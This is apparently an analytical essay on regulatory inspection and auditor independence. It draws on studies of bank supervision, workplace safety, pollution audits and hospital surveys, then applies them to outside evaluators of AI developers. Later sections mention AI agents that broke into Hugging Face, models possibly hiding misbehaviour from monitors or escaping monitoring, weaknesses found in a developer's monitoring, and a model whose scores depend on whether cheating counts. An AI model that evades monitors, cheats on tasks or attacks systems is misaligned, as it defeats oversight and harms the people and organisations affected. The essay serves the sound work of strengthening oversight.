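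A separate withdrawal led to similar behaviour. Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Manela studied banks whose regulator had closed the field offices that supervised them. Manela reports that these banks paid out cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail, compared with similar banks in the same place at the same time. However, Kandrac and Schlusche cite research by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were.

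### What supervisors foresee and what strictness does

Withdrawing examiners matters less if they can't recognise trouble anyway. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), a working paper by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, tests how well they recognise it, using confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of US commercial banks between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks failed in that time. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

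In the last year before failure, 70% of the ratings were 5 and only 7% were 1 or 2. Ratings from that year could be used to identify about three-quarters of the coming failures, with false alarms for less than 1% of other banks. The ratings were much less informative over the five years before failure, when about half were still 1 or 2 and simple financial ratios predicted failure better. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, had a rating of 2.

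The ratings also appear to predict failures better than they do, because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the insurer's preferred day for closing banks. A rating of 5 can therefore be partly a forecast and partly a sign that supervisors are about to close the bank.

Many smaller banks with state charters alternate between federal examiners and state examiners, who tend to be more lenient. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some of these banks were due for a federal examination for reasons unrelated to their health. Correia and colleagues used this schedule to estimate the effect of stricter examination during the crisis that followed.

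Stricter supervision raised the chance that a bank would fail by the end of 2013 by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect given the average chance of 3.4%. Among the banks that did fail, those under stricter supervision closed more than a year earlier. Their failures also cost the insurer less as a share of the bank's assets, by about 9 percentage points against an average of 22%. The results on timing and cost come from only 116 failures, and the cost result is borderline statistically significant. A drawback of stricter supervision was that the affected banks lent less in every category and employed fewer people.

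This result differs from the Ninth District's, where weaker supervision led to more failures, because the timing was different. Supervisors in the 1980s were missing while savings banks were deciding what risks to take, so more savings banks got into trouble. The stricter examiners of 2008 arrived when the bad loans were already on the books, and closed banks that more lenient examiners would have left open. Failures can rise for either reason, so their number alone doesn't show whether supervision has improved. The cost of each failure is more useful, and in both studies it was lower where supervision was stronger. However, Correia and colleagues varied only the strictness of examiners, and none of the banks in their comparison lost its examiners altogether.

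Their work also shows that a bank's own accounts are less independent of examiners than they seem. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its reported equity downwards. Over the five years before failure, equity typically fell by about 9 percentage points of assets, and roughly 4 of those points appeared only when banks revised accounts they had already filed. Examiners appear to have forced some of these revisions, since banks made them more often after a visit from the stricter federal examiners. Without examiners, a bank can look healthier on paper because its problems go unrecorded, just as a plant without inspectors has fewer violations on record.

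### When every inspector stops at once

In March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration postponed most inspections of foreign drug factories because of the pandemic, and soon after suspended routine domestic inspections. With fewer visits, inspectors had fewer chances to record violations, so a drop in recorded violations that year would be weak evidence about the quality of the medicines. Injuries to patients from defective drugs would be a better measure. Recalls are an imperfect measure because some begin with an inspection.

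The pause is also a weaker natural experiment than the move from Little Rock. Most factories lost their routine inspections at about the same time, leaving few similar factories under normal inspection for comparison. The pandemic also disrupted factories' staffing, supplies and orders. It would therefore be hard to tell how much the missing inspectors contributed to any rise in defects, and other changes might have hidden their effect.

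Bank examiners also changed their in-person visits during the pandemic, and some community banks had already moved to an 18-month examination cycle. Bank Director cited the Ninth District as a warning about both changes. The comparison is loose because supervisors who visit less often keep their jobs and their knowledge of each bank, while the Ninth District lost that knowledge when its staff resigned.

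### How long the harm took to appear

Savings banks in the Ninth District changed their lending almost immediately. The shift was visible in their financial reports by mid-1984, less than a year after the move, and continued until the end of 1985. The losses came later, because a construction loan can look sound until the developer runs out of money, and a fast-growing lender has many loans too new to have gone wrong. The wider savings-bank crisis began only after mid-1985. Kandrac and Schlusche followed failures until 1990 and included some institutions whose failure was by then inevitable, though they lasted until 1992.

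Replacing the supervisors was also slow. Examinations did not return to their earlier level until 1986, and only with help from visiting examiners from the rest of the country. New recruits needed training, and even experienced visitors lacked the informal knowledge of each institution that the Little Rock staff had built up over years.

The usual signs of trouble were therefore misleading for the first two years. Someone reviewing the move in mid-1985 would have seen savings banks growing quickly, with reported capital that had risen slightly relative to their peers'. To foresee the harm, the reviewer would have had to examine what kinds of loans the banks were making and how much of their reported capital was real.

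## How much does an extra inspection achieve?

The Ninth District lost most of its supervisors within months, but most cuts are smaller. A regulator with less money usually drops only some visits, so the harm depends on what those visits would have achieved. Economists call the effect of one more or one fewer visit the marginal effect. The best measurements come from adding visits, and two of the best-known studies seem to disagree. In California, a single inspection was followed by years of fewer injuries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, doubling the number of inspections hardly changed pollution.

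### Random visits in California

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is misleading if inspectors choose where to go. They often visit places where someone has just been hurt or has complained, so those places have more injuries to begin with. Injury rates also tend to fall after a bad spell whether or not anyone visits. Suppose a warehouse usually has four injuries a year, but one year it has ten and an inspector comes. The next year it will probably have about four again, so the inspection will seem to have prevented about six injuries even if it had no effect.

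Random selection avoids both problems. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of the chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible, paired by industry and part of the state. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. If both estimates are right, the average injury also became about 18% less expensive. Both estimates have wide margins of error, with 95% confidence intervals of 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs.

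The researchers measured injuries by workers' compensation claims. Citations would have been a poor measure for the same reason that recorded violations were at the nuclear plants. Employers must also keep injury logs, but inspectors often find them incomplete and demand better ones, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries, as Levine (2012) explained in testimony to a House subcommittee. In the late 1980s, federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Inspections do not give employers the same incentive to record more compensation claims.

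The decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. Levine suggests that employers may have fixed the violations, learned from the inspector or become more aware of hazards. Some of these improvements, such as a guard bolted onto a saw, would last after the inspection.

Levine and his colleagues found no sign that the improvement reduced employment or sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The confidence interval for employment excludes any fall of more than about 0.5%, but the interval for sales includes falls of up to 8.4%, so a moderate fall in sales remains possible.

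Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, including indirect costs such as lost production. He based this on the 26% fall in costs and a survey of executives' estimates of the indirect costs. With the 9.4% figure instead, the range would be about $35,000 to $71,000.

He also called the study a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only as moderate. The researchers never saw the list from which the agency had picked firms to inspect, so they had to assemble a comparison group from uninspected firms. The agency may have picked some of those firms but not visited them. The reviewers still thought that inspections explained at least part of the decline, because the two groups had similar injury records beforehand.

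A larger study of federal inspections makes this weakness less worrying. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them (Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024). One of its programmes targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to the study's funder (Arnold Ventures, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*). OSHA could not visit all of these, so it chose among them at random. The planned sample was about 29,000 eligible workplaces (AISP, *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

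### Twice as many visits in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. The researchers doubled the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than before.

The researchers' explanation is that the regulator was already sending its inspectors to the plants it thought were worst. Half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. A plant caught in a modest violation also has little reason to spend money on cleaning up if the regulator saves its penalties for the worst cases.

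The experiment changed two things at once, the number of inspections and the way of choosing them. To separate the two, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the regulator picks plants and used the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model's assumption that the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as it can with the information it has. That information was poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. (The same economists ran a separate experiment in Gujarat on how pollution auditors' pay affects their reports.)

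The American inspections were random too, so random selection alone can't explain why they worked better. One likely reason is that the American regulators drew names from lists of dangerous industries or workplaces, most of which an inspector would rarely reach. In Gujarat, the worst plants were already receiving frequent visits, so extra visits added less. The kind of harm may also matter. Pollution controls often cost money every day they run, so a plant can switch them on for an inspection and off afterwards. An employer can't do that as easily with a new fire exit.

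### Where to send the next inspector

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. It could have prevented up to twice as many as it did by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

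Sending inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries can mean passing over more dangerous workplaces. Suppose a foundry can expect 50 serious injuries over five years, and a visit would prevent 4% of them, or two. A warehouse can expect 30, and a visit would prevent 15%, or 4.5, so the inspector would do more good at the warehouse. To choose workplaces this way, a regulator has to know how much inspections reduce injuries at different workplaces, which is hard to learn unless it makes some visits at random. Forecasting injuries is easier, and OSHA would apparently have prevented nearly as many by relying on such forecasts.

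At the top of this estimate, OSHA could have prevented as many injuries with half as many inspections. The figure comes from a calculation on past data, and nobody has yet shown that a regulator using the algorithm would get the same result, so a regulator facing a cut can't yet be sure that choosing inspections better would make up the loss. Employers who learned that the algorithm rarely selected firms like theirs might also become careless. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) recommend the approach to agencies with tight budgets but acknowledge concerns about the fairness and transparency of "black box" predictions.

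Changing which sites are inspected also achieves less where inspectors already choose well. OSHA's programme picked at random from a list of dangerous workplaces, which left much room for improvement. The Gujarat regulator had already concentrated its visits heavily, so it could expect less from reallocating them unless it also got better information.

### When everyone knows the date

Even a well-chosen inspection can mislead if people know when it is coming. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for particles in outdoor air and judges counties by readings from a network of monitors. Monitors are expensive to run, so many operate only one day in six. The EPA has traditionally published all of the following year's dates in advance.

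Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites with one-day-in-six monitors between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. It is hard to think of anything other than monitoring that would make the air cleaner on exactly the days the EPA schedules for it.

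Zou found no such gap near monitors that ran every day. At 490 sites where a monitor that ran one day in six was shut down, satellite data showed that the gap then closed, because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others. People had therefore been polluting less on monitored days, with little sign that they moved the pollution to other days.

This made the air slightly cleaner, but a 1.6% reduction on one day in six lowers average pollution by less than 0.3%. The official readings, meanwhile, are 1.6% lower than actual pollution on most days. The larger problem is that a county can appear to meet a pollution limit while exceeding it.

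Local governments may have helped create the gap, since the EPA penalizes whole counties and governments know when their readings are close to the limit. Many cities issue warnings on days with bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data, so the warnings can't explain the whole gap.

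A predictable schedule leads to gaming only if a bad reading has consequences. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. More than 800 other sites measured hazardous pollutants with no regulatory limit. Most of them used the same calendar, but Zou found no gap around these sites.

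More frequent monitoring might reduce the gaming. Near monitors that ran one day in three, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which could be chance. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when such monitors were offline. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zou's data end in 2013 and cover particles of all sizes through the whole height of the atmosphere.

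The Inspector General also found that pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. The calendar can't explain this, because daily monitors have no scheduled days off. Local agencies could be switching them off when they expect bad air, though the Inspector General did not find evidence of misconduct at any specific site. The equipment could also be breaking down more often in smoke or heat. Whatever the cause, 18% of the sites where air was worse when monitors were offline would switch from meeting the standard to failing it if the readings included the missing pollution. The EPA agreed to restrict access to the calendar and to screen for suspicious sites using other measurements.

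### Hospitals under observation

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older and disabled patients insured by Medicare who were admitted during these inspections with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

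Across 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 people admitted in inspection weeks, with a confidence interval of roughly 25 to 540. The researchers also assigned false inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the changes these dates produced. At major teaching hospitals the adjusted difference was about three times as large, though also uncertain.

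Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. Rates of hospital infection and other outcomes that inspectors care about did not clearly change. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article on the study, that the researchers suspect doctors and nurses paid closer attention. The effect faded soon after the inspectors left, as one would expect if attention was the cause.

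This makes the value of an extra visit very different from its value in California. A hospital inspected every two years spends about 1% of its weeks under observation. Doubling the number of visits would raise that to 2%, so few additional patients would be in the hospital during an inspection. The benefit could be much larger if not knowing when inspectors will arrive leads hospitals to keep their standards higher all year. The study can't show whether this happens, because it compares weeks at the same hospitals, and an effect present in every week cancels out.

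### Why a cut is not an increase in reverse

Since doubling inspections did little in Gujarat, it might seem that the regulator could halve them at little cost. This does not follow, because the experiment added random visits and a cut would remove visits that the regulator had chosen. Suppose a regulator makes 100 visits a year. The best 50 prevent 10 tonnes of pollution each, and the other 50 prevent 4 tonnes each. The next 50 plants on its list are cleaner, and visiting them would prevent only 1 tonne each. A change of 50 visits could then have any of these effects:

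| Change | Effect on pollution prevented |
|---|---|
| 50 more visits | 50 tonnes more |
| 50 fewer, dropping the least useful | 200 tonnes less |
| 50 fewer, dropped at random | 350 tonnes less |
| 50 fewer, dropping the most useful | 500 tonnes less |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a regulator makes its most useful visits first. Even a carefully planned cut does more harm than an equal increase would do good. An unplanned cut can be much worse, because the inspectors who leave may be the ones who know where the problems are, as happened in Little Rock. Similarly, if an AI developer gave its red team more time and the testers found little more, the developer could not conclude that the original time was wasted.

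Cutting inspections can also do harm by weakening deterrence. Levine points out that the California study did not measure how the threat of an inspection affects other workplaces. The uninspected firms in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come. Suppose a typical firm would have 100 injuries if there were no inspectors, the threat of a visit reduces this to 80, and an actual visit reduces it by another 9%, to about 73. The study would detect only the drop from 80 to 73. If the state abolished inspections, injuries could eventually return to 100. A small cut might leave the threat almost intact, but nobody has measured how large a cut would have to be before firms stopped taking the threat seriously.

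Cuts can also make the remaining checks easier to predict. According to 1993 EPA figures cited by Zou, an air monitor cost about $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran one day in six. The cheaper schedule saves about half the money but loses five-sixths of the readings. If the schedule is public, people also know which days are monitored, so the remaining readings become less reliable.

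The harm may also be delayed, as in the Ninth District. If a visit reduces injuries for five years, a regulator that stops its random inspections today will still benefit from visits made in the previous four years. Injuries would rise gradually as those effects wore off.

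## Does it matter who the auditor works for?

An extra inspection improves safety only if the inspector reports what they find. The inspectors in California and Gujarat worked for the government, but in many industries a company chooses and pays the auditor who checks it. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client to one who doesn't. Some AI evaluators take no money from developers, but they can't do their work unless developers give them access.

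### Buying a good report in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires its own audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and send the results to the regulator. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

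Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, alongside their experiment with extra inspections. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
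- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

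The colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system and found pollution above the limits far more often than the auditors reported. Auditors under that system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit. Of the colleges' readings, 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors'.

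The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because firms that audited plants in both groups in the same year reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. Some misreporting continued. At the assigned plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

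About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving penalties for the worst cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

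### Which change made auditors honest?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but there is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently checked one of their readings, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too.

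Higher pay alone would probably have changed little. Firms that worked in both groups had the extra income at whichever plant they visited, yet they reported less truthfully at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks could have made more money by keeping the raise and continuing to invent readings. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

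The raise may still have been necessary, because an auditor paid 24,000 rupees for work that cost 40,000 would have lost money by being honest, however often someone checked.

Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues mention research on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. In 2002, the United States put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body that can investigate and fine them, an arrangement similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed such incentives.

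### Who pays AI evaluators?

METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work without human help and whether developers could lose control of them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It has other funding, including about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026 (METR's *Updates*). A developer therefore can't punish METR by withholding a fee, as a plant in Gujarat could with its auditor.

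A developer could still refuse to share its next model with METR. METR also relies on developers for much of its evidence. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR worked largely from Anthropic's own tests and observations. It had measured some Claude models itself, but for other purposes.

There is some evidence that METR can criticise a developer and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review saying that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which published reviews of two parts of the company's next risk report that autumn. This is only one developer's response, and it can't show whether evaluators leave other criticisms out of their reports to protect a relationship.

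### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as its employees, an arrangement it compared to bank examination. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Independence would not solve that problem, just as it did not help the two field supervisors left in the Ninth District.

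OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their scope:

| Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|
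| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

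Apollo will send six people for four months, though The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that the start date was still unknown. OpenAI can limit what Apollo's team sees for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and access that OpenAI has agreed to.

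Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than to audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hoped to be bought by a developer would have a strong reason to please it, even if it charged nothing for the evaluation.

Researchers outside OpenAI criticised the limits on evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not already approved contacts Apollo, Apollo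 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied to the criticism that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What the public gets to read

An evaluator can have good access and still be unable to tell the public what it found. METR described this problem when it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

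Other companies have had similar control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer received a private report, then approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

The terms were tighter for a three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes. The terms of OpenAI's three arrangements differ most in what evaluators can tell readers about missing material:

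| Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI could withhold | What the evaluator could disclose about this |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Anything that depended on non-public information, including conclusions | METR told readers that OpenAI had this right |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring review | The full report, and sensitive information in the summary | They could not independently disclose the redactions |
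| Apollo's embedded evaluation | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are better for readers than those of the monitoring review, but they include an extra restriction on publishing what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer says that colleagues skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though they might not know what it was.

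### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate an attack that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood, which examined OpenAI's records of the attack.

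OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on October 1 and said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)). The researchers publicly disputed this a week later. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing intellectual property. Korbak wrote that he was given no written reasons and was told only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

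Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI's research leaders responded on October 9 that an investigation had found a significant breach of trust, beyond what the three fired researchers had described. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns (statement in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company also said that the three had broken its rules more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

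Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Balesni and Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but five weeks later it announced the new agreement with METR. The three also said that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. This is plausible even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what the researchers did wrong may avoid permitted conversations with evaluators, though nobody has measured whether they do.

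### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. METR has worked with several competing companies, so a researcher who learned one developer's training methods could pass them to a rival, even by accident. CNA reports that AI companies worry about this. A detailed account of a weakness in a monitoring system could also help someone exploit it before the developer fixes it.

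Hackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the second. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with copies of unreleased models or training code would be a more attractive target, which is a reason to have it work on the developer's own devices.

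METR accepts much of this argument. It thinks developers' checking reports for intellectual property is very reasonable, and it sees value in developers being able to share technical details in confidence. It was even glad to try out methods with OpenAI without the extra friction of formal oversight. But it argues that evaluators will need deeper access as models improve. A model that had learned to hide misbehaviour from its developer's monitors could look well behaved in ordinary pre-release tests, and METR thinks evaluators can't rule this out without access to internal systems.

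Secrecy is easier to justify for technical details than for conclusions. A developer can remove the code that shows how an agent could escape monitoring and still let the evaluator report that escape is possible. Apollo's terms partly follow this distinction, but they still let OpenAI remove the evidence for a conclusion, so readers may have to trust Apollo's judgment.

### Could the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

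If developers paid into a common fund, evaluators who now charge them directly would have less reason to please a particular client. The fund would add little to METR's independence, since METR already takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It also wouldn't stop a developer from refusing access.

**Random assignment** would stop developers from choosing the evaluators they expect to be lenient, but someone would need the power to make developers accept the evaluator they were assigned. In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity, yet roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, some because they had closed or claimed exemption. Under the AI Act, European Union officials can appoint independent experts to examine a model and can fine a developer that refuses them access, but that power is meant for specific investigations,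 not for assigning every developer a regular auditor. Evaluators also specialise, so the draw would have to be limited to those qualified for the task. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as seems likely at an AI developer.

A second evaluator could back-check the first by repeating a random sample of its tests. This is easier in one respect than it was in Gujarat, where pollution could change between visits, because a saved checkpoint stays the same. But a repeated test can't reveal a danger that neither evaluator thought to test for, and honest evaluators can disagree. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. Back-checks would also be useful for verifying repairs. OpenAI told METR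 and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their summary.

Disclosing redactions requires only a contract clause, so developers could adopt the practice immediately. It lets readers distinguish a report in which the evaluator found nothing serious from one in which the developer removed something serious, though it doesn't find defects itself.

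Disclosure is the best place to start because it takes so little effort. A guaranteed right of access would do more for independence, since a developer could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by excluding its author. Guaranteeing access for regular evaluations would probably require a new law, or at least a commitment that a developer can't easily withdraw.

### What more money would buy

Extra funding would probably help auditors find more defects in AI models even if the auditors weren't independent. The auditors in Gujarat often skipped the measurements, and a higher fee alone gave them little reason to start. By contrast, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring and found weaknesses that the company says it has fixed. Developers often want to know about such faults, and extra testers can help them even if the public never reads the results. But however much funding evaluators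 have, a developer can still limit how many of them it lets in and ignore what they find.

Suppose a model has 20 defects, of which 10 are easy to fix and 10 are hard enough that fixing them would delay the launch. An evaluator finds half of each kind. If the findings stay private, the developer fixes all the easy defects reported but only 20% of the hard ones, for a total of 6. A larger budget that let the evaluator find 70% of each kind would raise the total to 8.4. If the evaluator could instead publish its findings, and this led the developer to fix 80% of the hard defects reported, the total would be 9 with no extra money. With both changes, it would be 12.6.

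These figures are invented, and the benefit they show from independence depends on the assumption that publication makes developers fix more problems. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cleaned up when honest reports reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An AI developer that ignores a critical report may face bad publicity or a lawsuit, but no study has measured whether those are enough to change its behavior.

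## Do faster releases and smaller test teams produce worse products?

Earlier sections covered outside inspectors and auditors of banks, factories and hospitals. Software is closer to AI because the developer usually tests its own product, decides when to release it and can change it afterwards. Many software companies now release every few weeks instead of every year or two, which leaves less time to test each release. The web browser Firefox is a well-studied example.

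### Firefox speeds up

Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version of Firefox about once a year. It then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, compared 25 versions from before the switch, including small updates, with 11 from after it. A 2014 follow-up by Khomh, Adams and colleagues, *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, added detail and the views of two Mozilla engineers.

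| Measure | Yearly major releases | Six-week major releases |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | Similar | Similar |
| Crashes per day | Similar | Similar |
| Typical running time before a crash | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Median time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days |
| Share of reported bugs fixed | At least half in almost every version | Under half in every version |

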